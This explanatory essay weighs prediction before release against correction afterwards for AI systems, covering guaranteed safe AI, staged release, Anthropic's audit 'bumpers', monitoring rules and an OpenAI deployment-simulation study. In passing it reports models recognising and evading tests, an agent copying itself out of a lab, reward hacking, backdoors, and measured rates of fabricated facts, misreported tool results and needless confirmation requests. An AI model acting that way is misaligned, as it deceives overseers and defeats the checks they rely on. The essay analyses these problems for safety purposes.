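Correction can also become impossible for systems that pose no threat to humanity. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a repaired version reaches only the people who choose to switch to it.

The people least likely to switch to a corrected model may be those whose behaviour made the correction necessary. Suppose a published model turns out to give usable instructions for a serious crime, and 99,000 of the 100,000 people who downloaded it install a repaired version. The thousand who keep the old one could include everyone who wanted the instructions, in which case the repair would have prevented none of the misuse.

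Publishing a model's weights also makes it harder for the developer to predict what the model could do, because other people can retrain it and remove the prompt and filters it was tested with. The developer can get some idea by trying to remove the safeguards before publication, but outsiders will have years to try and will have better methods.

The best reply is that people can correct something other than the weights. If a published model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the program's makers can fix it. The developer can also run the model privately for some months and publish it only if nothing serious comes up. Neither measure helps much with a harm that is hard to defend against and is discovered only after publication.

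Special hardware might restore some control. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions chips that would provably run only in certain places, stop after a set time or shut down on a remote command. A developer could then disable a faulty model, but only where it ran on such chips. Keeping the weights private isn't fully safe either. Carlsmith describes an agent that copies itself out of a laboratory and multiplies on other people's servers, where its developer could not recall it, just as it could not recall a model with published weights.

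This argument holds up well, but it applies only to the decision to publish a model. Before publishing, developers have to find any problem that might lead them to recall it. The argument gives no reason to stop correcting a model that stays on the developer's own computers, and running a model privately for a time is one of the better ways to find out whether it is safe to publish.

### A system designed to need no correction

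A more ambitious idea is to design a system so well that nobody needs to correct it later. Remmelt Ellen and Tamsin Leake, who write about AI alignment, disagreed about this in an online exchange.

Ellen holds that control always consists of detecting and correcting deviations. An AGI would act on a world too complex for it to measure completely. Unless it kept checking its picture of the world against events, that picture would become less accurate, and small errors could grow into large ones. Any method of keeping it aligned must therefore contain a feedback loop.

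Ellen also argues that even a loop would not be enough. Monitoring everything that a piece of code does to its surroundings takes more code than the piece itself contains, so no system can check all its own side effects. Checking also takes time, and the effects spread in the meantime. Some uncorrected effects will happen to help machine parts survive and multiply, and those effects will persist. Machines need different conditions than human bodies do, so Ellen concludes that the environment would gradually change until people could no longer live in it.

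Leake denies that a correction loop is always necessary. In Leake's approach, researchers write out a goal fully in mathematics and build an AI that pursues it. This first AI doesn't interact with the world. It takes one action, probably designing a second AI that will keep its goal intact indefinitely using error-correcting codes, which detect and repair damage to stored data. The second AI then takes charge of the world. If its own machinery began to make the planet unlivable, it would be aligned and intelligent enough to notice and change course.

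Ellen replied that Leake had asserted this robustness without demonstrating it. Error correction at one level does not protect the next level. A checksum, a number computed from a message to detect damage in transit, will catch a garbled message but not a virus that arrives intact.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Leake rules out a loop of detecting and correcting errors only for the first AI. The second would have to observe the world to steer it, so it would detect and correct errors itself, and only correction by people would disappear. The outcome then depends on whether the researchers wrote down the right goal. Error-correcting codes can't help with that, since they preserve a mistaken goal just as well as the right one.

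Ellen has not shown that control must fail, either. A control loop such as a thermostat can ignore most of what happens around it if that doesn't matter for its target. Ellen would need to show that some of the ignored effects are deadly and grow faster than any loop can respond. Ellen describes how this might happen but gives no formal proof.

Yudkowsky believes people will get only one critical try, but he rejects this as an argument for building a system that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and so can safely refuse their corrections. He thinks human values are far too complicated to teach to such a system at the first attempt. He considers a system that accepts correction slightly less hopeless, though he expects that to fail too. A design that needs no human correction may be possible in principle, but neither Leake nor anyone else has shown that a particular design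 would work. The idea is therefore a research aim and no reason to stop correcting existing systems.

### Proving behaviour within bounds

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite. Better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. Dalrymple's group wants AI development to make a similar move from testing to theory, because tests can find faults but can't show that none remain. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

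The proposal called guaranteed safe AI has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

For example, a car might need two seconds to stop. Its specification is that it never hits a pedestrian, and the world model allows pedestrians to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. A pedestrian can therefore cover up to 6 metres while the car is stopping. If the car drives on only when nobody is within 6 metres of the stretch it needs for stopping, the verifier can prove that it will always stop in time.

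The proof covers everything a pedestrian could do within the limit, so it doesn't need an accurate prediction of what any particular pedestrian will do. This is an important advantage over ordinary feedforward, which does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people as a set of possible behaviours because an accurate model of a human being would probably be unreadable. But a wide margin makes the system less useful. A car that allowed for sprinters at 10 metres per second would need 20 metres clear on each side and might never get down a city street. If the limit stays at 3 metres per second, a cyclist can enter the car's path sooner than the proof allows for, even though the proof contains no mistake.

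Specifications are easy to write for some tasks and very hard for others. If an AI translates a program between programming languages, the specification can require both versions to do the same thing. For a DNA synthesiser, the specification can list pathogens the machine must never produce. But nobody knows how to write "never give harmful advice" in mathematical form. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable stand-in for harm would become less reliable once an AI was optimised against it (Goodhart's law).

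Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods by strictness, from level 0, with no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Standardised tests are at level 2, and strong guarantees begin at level 8. People can trust a long proof without understanding it, because a program can check it for them. Checking a proof is much easier than discovering one, and a proof-checking program can be as short as a few hundred lines of code.

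### The world model is also a prediction

The obvious objection is that a proof about a model applies to the real world only as far as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can include this uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

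(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For an ε of one in a thousand, the formula gives a lower limit of 37 per cent over 1,000 steps. Reducing ε to one in 100,000 raises the limit to 99 per cent, but over a million steps it falls below one in 20,000. The system may do much better than that, but the guarantee is then very weak. Someone also has to estimate ε, and the verifier can't derive it from the model.

They also argue that an AI could endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. At most, this shows that the AI could have such a model, perhaps in a form nobody can check. Destroying something can also take much less understanding than keeping it safe.

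Dalrymple and colleagues' remaining answer is better. They argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing so engineers can check them. For self-driving cars, they propose monitors that check on the road whether the assumptions still hold. If the assumptions fail, the car switches to a backup system that relies on weaker ones and guarantees only the most important safety rules. In control terms, this is largely feedforward with a measured disturbance, because the car reacts to the broken assumption before an accident happens. Unlike one-time calibration, it still requires measurement during use.

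### Where the work stood in 2025 and 2026

The first author, David Dalrymple, also directed Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One part was meant to fund specialised AI systems that could use the programme's verification tools. Dalrymple dropped this part shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway.

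The programme shifted its focus to the tools themselves. It had planned to use them mainly to control physical machinery, but now extended them to software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. As a demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security, which would protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A decade earlier, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA had shown that such proofs can make software meaningfully secure. Dalrymple hoped AI would make the proofs faster and cheaper to produce.

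ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that many AI agents would use to produce proven software and other products quickly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* names cybersecurity as the field where the programme will show the toolkit's value.

The programme has therefore moved towards problems that people can specify in writing. A firewall proven correct could block forbidden traffic even when attacked by a highly capable AI, as long as the proof's assumptions held. Such a proof would not show whether an assistant gives sound advice. Proof is a good basis for confidence in components with narrow, exact requirements, but the programme so far offers no comparable proof for a general assistant.

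Dalrymple himself has become less worried, partly because he finds current models better aligned than he had expected. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent even if alignment research makes no further progress.

### A tested version as a known object

Another, more modest argument for leaving a system alone after testing is that its weights stay fixed, so the test results still apply. If users report a fault, an engineer can look for it by running the same weights on the same input, and an outside auditor can examine the version the public is using. A system that learns from every conversation may have changed by the time anyone examines it. Old tests also only partly cover a corrected version, so a developer who makes a small fix every week may end up with a system that nobody has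 tested properly.

People can know a model's exact weights without knowing how it will behave. For example, an attacker can build in a backdoor, which makes the model behave badly when it encounters a hidden trigger. Testers have almost no chance of finding the backdoor unless they know the trigger.

More often the weights stay the same but the inputs change. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without an accident. If other drivers then learn that such cars always give way, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the old result no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of powerful AI should assume that shifts like this will happen, because using the system creates new situations. A developer who freezes the weights still needs information from use to find out when the test results have stopped applying.

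## The case for combining prediction with correction

Most people who build or regulate AI systems want testing before release and correction after it, because the two remove different errors. Testing acts as feedforward control, which removes the part of a disturbance that someone foresaw, and later correction acts as feedback, which removes what the forecast missed.

The example with one input shows how they divide the work. A change in the world raised the output by 2, and each round of correction removed 80 per cent of the miss. If d is the effect of the disturbance, p the forecast of it and L the loop gain, the miss after k rounds is

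miss = (d − p) × (1 − L)ᵏ.

| Method | Miss at first | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 1.8, no correction | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correction, no forecast | 2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Forecast of 1.8 and correction | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Forecast of 4 and correction | −2 | −0.4 | −0.08 |

The forecast determines how large the first error is, and the loop gain determines how fast that error shrinks. Even a forecast of twice the true size does no lasting damage if correction follows, but a good forecast can't make up for a bad sensor.

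### A controller with two parts

Engineers often build prediction and correction as separate parts, a design called two-degree-of-freedom control because they can tune each part independently. The predictive part works out which settings should reach the target and how the system should behave on the way. The corrective part compares measurements with that expected course, not with the final target.

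Suppose an oven has to heat up from 20 °C to 200 °C, and the plan has it at 110 °C after ten minutes. If it is at 110 °C by then, the correcting part does nothing, even though the oven is still 90 degrees below the target. If it has only reached 95 °C, the correcting part adds heat. A controller that knew only the final target would respond to the whole 90 degrees and might overshoot. An engineer could make it gentler, but then it would also respond weakly when someone opened the door. Combining prediction with correction lets the engineer limit overshoot without weakening the response to disturbances like this.

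The same distinction matters when a developer gives more people access to an AI system. If 1,000 users sent 5 complaints, 10,000 users should send about 50. A developer who has written that forecast down can ignore 52 complaints and investigate 90. Without the forecast, staff may overreact to 52 complaints or explain away 90.

### Staged release with stated conditions

The nearest AI counterpart to this design is a staged release. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps, but a series of steps works as a controller only if the developer also forecasts the result of each step and decides in advance what would justify widening access, pausing or rolling back. For the shop's refund assistant, with a grader checking every answer and an expected error rate of 2 per cent, the conditions might look like this:

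| Stage | Conversations | Wrong answers expected | Continue | Pause and investigate | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop staff | 1,000 | 20 | Up to 25 | 26 to 50 | Over 50 |
| One region | 10,000 | 200 | Up to 230 | 231 to 500 | Over 500 |
| All customers | 100,000 | 2,000 | Up to 2,100 | 2,101 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |

The margin for continuing narrows from 25 per cent above the forecast to 5 per cent, because chance matters less in a larger sample. A shop would probably also roll back the first time certain faults occur, such as showing one customer another's address.

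Releasing a system in stages also limits how many rare failures are likely at each stage. If n conversations pass without a serious failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean conversations, the rate could still be 3 in 1,000, which would mean about 30 serious failures if the next stage had 10,000 conversations and about 3,000 if it had a million.

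This calculation holds only if the next users resemble the present ones. Shop staff know the refund rules and don't try to cheat the assistant, so their conversations reveal little about customers who try to cheat it. The developer can narrow the gap by first running the assistant on recorded customer requests (simulated deployment). An attacker who waits until everyone has access will still go undetected in every earlier stage. A rollback restores only the software, so the shop must still deal with customers who were promised refunds by the assistant.

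### Anthropic's bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay from Anthropic that presents its author's own opinions, proposes that developers of early AGI systems accept that they can't reliably give a model the right values, and concentrate on noticing when they have failed. The title compares this approach to the bumpers along a bowling lane's gutters, which bounce a badly aimed ball back into the lane.

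The developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text, and fine-tunes it to be helpful, harmless and honest. Several times during this process, auditors use many methods in parallel to look for signs of misalignment. They examine the model's internal representations, try to provoke bad behaviour, and prompt the model outside its usual role as an assistant. If they find a warning sign, researchers look for the approximate cause, for example in the training logs. They then rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. Once the auditors find no more warning signs, the developer releases the model gradually and keeps monitoring it. If a serious warning sign appears in use, the developer looks for the cause again. If attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer should change plans and explain why alignment looks so hard.

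Most of this feedback happens before release, and monitoring after release serves as a second set of bumpers. In a small example that Anthropic gives from its own work, tests of partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 found reward hacking on programming tasks, meaning that the model earned its reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. Changes to the training reduced the problem but did not remove it, and Anthropic released the model anyway because it judged the model worth having on balance.

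The plan rests on Anthropic's expectation that developers won't soon understand misalignment well enough to predict whether a given training run will succeed, but that known methods could detect a dangerously misaligned early AGI before it did irreparable harm. The drawback is that developers largely give up on the highly confident, principled arguments for safety that Dalrymple's group wants.

### When the checks fail together

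Anthropic doesn't consider any single check reliable enough, and relies on half a dozen "largely-independent" ones. If each check missed 30 per cent of misaligned models and the misses were independent, only 0.3⁶, or about 0.07 per cent, of misaligned models would pass all six.

Now suppose that one misaligned model in ten can recognise tests and behave well during them, and so passes every check. Each check could still miss 30 per cent of misaligned models overall, so individually it would look no worse than before. But the six together would now miss about 10 per cent, more than a hundred times as many as before, and a seventh check with the same weakness would hardly help.

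Repeated attempts make this worse, because the developer keeps training until some model passes. Let a be the share of attempts that produce an aligned model and m the chance that the checks miss a misaligned one. If aligned models always pass, the misaligned share of the models that pass is

(1 − a)m / (a + (1 − a)m).

| Checks | If half of attempts are misaligned | If 95 per cent are misaligned |
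|---|---|---|
| Six independent checks | 0.07 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| Six checks with the shared weakness | 9 per cent | 66 per cent |

A long run of failures is therefore bad news even when the last attempt passes, since it suggests that the training method rarely works. The formula also leaves out the danger that changes made in response to the checks will teach the model to evade them. Anthropic acknowledges this selection pressure, but thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks might repeat the process thousands of times without weakening them much, while a developer with two or three could be misled after a handful of attempts. One remedy is to hold back some new checks until late in the process.

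Anthropic also wants researchers who know all the checks to try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. Success would reveal a weakness the checks share, but failure would be only weak evidence of safety, because the researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned. The essay limits its claim to systems at about the level of human experts, and acknowledges that a system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find ways past the checks that no human tester would think of. Within that limit the proposal is sensible, but its safety depends far more on how different the checks are from one another than on how many there are.

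### What NIST found missing

Public bodies have begun to describe and regulate the monitoring half of the combination. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories and records what practitioners find difficult about each, without setting any rules.

| Category | What monitoring should establish | A difficulty |
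|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to compare with are often late, costly or unavailable |
| Operational | Whether the service runs steadily | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Whether people understand the system and get good results | Few studies examine how users and systems affect each other |
| Security | Whether the system withstands attack and misuse | A model may behave differently when monitored |
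| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Many organisations don't look for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether wider effects are good for people | Harm spread over thousands of people may not appear in any one incident |

Several of the gaps concern what happens after measurement. Workshop participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction, and said it was unclear what to do once they had detected an anomaly. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" An organisation in that position can detect problems but has no working process for correcting them, and better monitoring software won't supply one.

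These findings come from 87 papers and more than 250 workshop participants, so they show which problems specialists raise, but not how common each problem is. Rao and colleagues also say prediction benefits, because developers can compare test results with results from use to see where their tests are unrealistic.

### Monitoring as a legal duty in the EU

The European Union requires both prediction and correction for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Article 72 of the EU AI Act obliges the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements and to identify any need for immediate correction. Where relevant,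 the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems.

The provider has to monitor the system according to a written plan, which it includes in the technical documentation it prepares before sale. It therefore has to decide before release how it will find out about faults afterwards. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and companies that already monitor products under certain other EU laws may build the new duties into their existing systems.

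The start date for all this is not entirely clear. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments did not change the date for the chapter that contains Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore lists the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. The EU AI Act's *Reporting of Serious Incidents* page gives the same start date for the related duty to report serious incidents.

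On the most natural reading, the duty to monitor has formally applied since August 2026 but has little practical effect until the postponed requirements apply, because providers can't check systems against them before then. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, which includes a template, is also not due until 2 September 2027. The original Act required a binding template by February 2026.

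One transitional rule could discourage large corrections. The Act covers high-risk systems on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a company can stay outside the Act by leaving a mediocre old system alone. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

### Approving later changes in advance

A provider also needs permission to act on what monitoring finds. In medicine, a significant change to an approved device normally requires a new application to the regulator, which can take months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore accepts predetermined change control plans, under a 2022 law and guidance finalised in December 2024. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves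 the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

A hypothetical program flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them sooner. At approval it catches 92 per cent of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other images. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on images from new types of scanner. Every new version must be tested on images that the engineers have never used for training. It must catch at least 92 per cent of collapsed lungs overall and at least 90 per cent on each type of scanner, without more false alarms.

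A year later, several hospitals buy a portable scanner, and monitoring shows that the program catches only 84 per cent of collapsed lungs on images from it. The manufacturer retrains the program. The new version reaches 93 per cent on the portable scanner but drops to 88 per cent on the oldest type, so it fails testing and the approved version stays in use. A second attempt, trained with more images from old scanners, passes every test. The manufacturer releases it, records the change and tells the hospitals what changed. If it later wants the program to detect tumours as well, it must apply again, because the plan covered only collapsed lungs.

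The FDA has approved a rule for making corrections here, so it doesn't need to review each correction that complies with the rule. It was enough to foresee that new scanners would appear, without foreseeing the portable one. The law also requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't sell a poor device on the promise of fixing it later.

The plan has the same weakness as the bumpers. If the manufacturer tries twenty versions on the same test images, one may pass by luck, so later attempts need fresh images. The plan is also harder to apply to a general assistant. Doctors can eventually establish whether a lung had collapsed, but a developer can't list everything people will ask an assistant to do, or set a pass mark for each task.

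### Safety cases that data can overturn

Developers of general systems can instead write a safety case and keep it up to date. A safety case breaks a claim such as "this model is safe enough to release" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. If developers attach a measurement taken during use to every claim that might stop being true, they can see when the argument no longer holds and which claim has failed.

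For example, a developer might claim that its model will answer no more than one seriously dangerous request a month. The claim assumes that users make at most 100 such requests a month and that a filter blocks 99 per cent of them. Six months later, the product has become popular and the logs record 5,000 such requests a month. The filter works as well as before, but about 50 requests now get through. A developer who only retested the filter would miss the problem. Under the updated safety case, the developer must block at least 99.98 per cent of the requests, reduce their number or withdraw the claim.

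The method works only for claims that someone can measure. In this example, the logs must record the dangerous requests that the filter missed, which requires a separate check because the filter can't detect its own misses. The developer also has to decide in advance what to do if a premise fails, or staff may rewrite the argument until it supports the release again.

By September 2026, OpenAI had begun to write safety cases before certain training runs. These would cover dangers that arise before release, such as those in that summer's incidents. But a safety case for a model that does not yet exist has to start as a prediction from earlier models, and the developer can update it with observations only once training has begun.

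### Cost, privacy and reasons not to look

Continued monitoring costs money, and Rao and colleagues report that some organisations may avoid it for that reason. Human reviewers are expensive, as is the computing power needed to check long tasks by AI agents, and customers may not pay extra for either. Developers can avoid much of this cost by checking a random sample. To measure an error rate of about 1 per cent to within 0.2 percentage points, a developer needs to check roughly 9,500 randomly chosen conversations, whether the system handles a hundred thousand a day or a hundred million. Rare failures remain expensive to find, because someone has to examine about three million conversations without finding a failure to be reasonably confident that it occurs less than once in a million.

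Privacy is a harder problem, because the conversations that most need checking may be the most personal, such as those with a therapy app. Removing names may not be enough, since times and details of activity can still identify a user. Summaries of many conversations protect people better but hide the details that would explain a fault. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, also warn that governments that scan people's chats with AI limit political freedom. They mention that usage monitoring could be restricted to high-risk industries and businesses that deploy autonomous agents.

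The EU's 2026 amendments also let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data isn't enough. Providers must strictly control access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These limits reduce the intrusion, but users still have to trust a company to respect them.

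The most serious objection is that a company has little reason to look for its own failures. What it finds may lead to lawsuits, bad publicity or a delayed product, while a competitor that doesn't look avoids all three. A duty to report incidents can make this worse, since a company doesn't have to report what it never discovered. To prevent this, the EU's law requires providers to collect data "actively and systematically" as well as to report. The 2026 amendments also let the EU's AI Office inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines, though only for some systems, including many that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

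Stein and Dunlop propose that regulators give outside researchers access to AI systems, and that companies make a senior employee accountable for risks after release. They cite precedents in transport and healthcare. Independent accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries, and incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow. Both precedents suggest that outside scrutiny can overcome a company's reluctance to look for problems, if someone has the means and authority to act on the findings.

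## How well tests before release predict behaviour in use

A developer can check its own tests without waiting for an outside investigator by predicting how often a new model will misbehave, releasing it and counting how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI and published the forecasts beside the results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). Nobody outside the company can repeat the main analysis, because it uses private conversations, but the researchers report several results that count against their own method.

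Most safety tests use prompts written for the test or chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. These tests show how a model responds to difficult prompts, but not how often it fails in ordinary use, and they cover only the failures their writers thought of. Models can also often identify them as tests. The OpenAI researchers tried to avoid these problems by using real conversations.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

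The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The candidate model, which is the one awaiting release, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. A grader, itself a language model, counts the known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
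5. After release, the same grader counts the same things in real conversations with the new model.

Suppose a user has asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form. The simulation keeps GPT-5.2's first two answers and has GPT-5.4 answer the third question. It doesn't show how the user would have reacted, or where the conversation would have gone if GPT-5.4 had answered from the start. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

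Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concerned the content of replies, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and most of the others concerned honesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The forecasts cover a large part of ChatGPT's use, but the sample left out business customers, developers using the API, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

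Forecasts from simulations before release predict what the grader will flag, which may differ from what goes wrong. If the grader misses half the fabricated facts both in the simulation and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. Comparing forecasts with behaviour in use tests the prediction, but the grader has to be tested separately.

### Which way the rates moved

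A developer deciding on a release first wants to know whether a problem will become more or less common. The study compared the simulation's predictions with those of OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The tests cover nine categories of disallowed content, which gave 27 comparisons over three successive releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent), and the usual tests in 7 (54 per cent).

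The gap is real but less certain than the percentages suggest. Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model had failed any prompts. The tests therefore predicted no change, which the study counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the score is 9 out of 10, against 7 out of 10 for the usual tests. Across all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, it is 20 against 16. The sample is also so small that, even if the 13 cases were independent, a result of 12 correct would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 64 per cent to nearly 100.

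Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, the one model whose results the researchers had not seen when they finalized their forecasts. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the usual tests predicted two. The other nine cases came from earlier models, which the researchers simulated after their release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecasts of how often a behaviour will occur after release. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to confirm that a problem has become 20 per cent less frequent.

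### The rival forecast of no change

The researchers also compared the simulation with a forecast that took far less work, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. They had preregistered the comparison, publicly recording their hypothesis and scoring method in advance. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the counts they later observed. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the study found no support for its main hypothesis.

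Here too, a forecast helps only if its error is smaller than the true effect, which is now the change from the old model to the new one. Otherwise, assuming no change would be at least as accurate. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error as a share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 6% |
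| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 18% |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 66% |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 138% |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 357% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | about 3,300% |

The simulation was most useful where rates had changed a lot. It came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The rate of misreported tool results, for example, more than tripled, and a developer who relied on the old rate would have had no warning. Where the rate changed little, as with concealed uncertainty, the simulation's own distortions were larger than the change it was supposed to detect.

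This makes the method good at detecting large changes, but nobody knows before release which changes will be large. The average score also depends heavily on the most common failures. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted strongly against the simulation, while misreported tool results counted strongly for it. These three categories account for about 90% of the total difference.

The researchers filed their first predictions on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, after the period they covered had ended on 26 March, so "forecast" is a slightly loose term for the second set. No one on the team looked at the results until 21 April, so they could not have fitted the predictions to the outcome. But a developer deciding in early March would have had only the first set. Neither set beat the no-change forecast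 by more than chance could explain.

Williams and colleagues later found and corrected two mistakes that had favoured their method. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. After the corrections, the simulation still predicted rates better than the usual tests in 6 of 9 categories. Chance alone would produce so large an average advantage 4.7 per cent of the time. The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome.

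### The twenty-one-fold miss

Calculator hacking means that a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had looked something up. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. It had predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled. The comparison that produced the 92 per cent figure left out calculator hacking because the usual tests have no category for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92 per cent figure but did not mention this miss or the failure to beat the no-change forecast.

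A developer would have expected 17 cases in a million replies and got about 350. The difference may matter little for this fault, since a user who gets the right sum has lost little. But an estimate of 17 would have looked just as reassuring if the fault had been dangerous.

To find out where such errors come from, the researchers ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued real users' conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in behaviour must come from an unrealistic test environment, such as tools that behave differently. The original simulation used conversations with GPT-5.2, so the difference between the two simulations shows how much the conversations had changed.

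The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was in the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a test environment, whereas they can't stop users from changing what they ask.

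The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel out. If the environment produces only a third of the true rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast is two thirds of the true rate and looks fairly accurate. If engineers then fix the environment, the forecast rises to twice the true rate.

OpenAI has since changed how it makes the comparison. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on its next family of models, compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of with the old model's real rate. If the simulated environment halves the rate for both models, the predicted ratio is still correct. This works only when the distortion is the same for both, which is doubtful if the new model uses its tools differently. The system card reports a median environment error on GPT-5.5 of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned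 behaviour.

The system card also shows a practical difficulty with the fifth step. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, the model in between, but then changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. A developer who keeps improving the measurement may never build up a series of forecasts that can be compared with results. It can avoid this by running the old version alongside the new one until the results are in, at some extra cost.

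### Rates that vary while the model stays in place

The researchers tracked the rates weekly and found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. For the categories that varied most, replacing the model made the larger difference.

A model may produce harassment or invented facts at quite different rates in October and December, even if its weights stay the same. A single rate measured before release can therefore be right on average but wrong in most weeks, which matters for the argument that a tested system should be left alone.

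Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during these periods, so some of the variation may come from the developer's own corrections. Some may also be due to chance. GPT-5.2's sample of 200,000 conversations covers just over seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week. A fault that occurs 5 times in 100,000 replies would turn up once or twice in a week's sample, and a chance rise from one case to three would triple the measured rate. The finding is a good reason to distrust a single forecast for a whole deployment, but it doesn't establish how much users' habits alone can change the rates.

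The researchers concluded that simulations should use the most recent conversations available. They had used conversations from a longer period, hoping to cover more kinds of request.

### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

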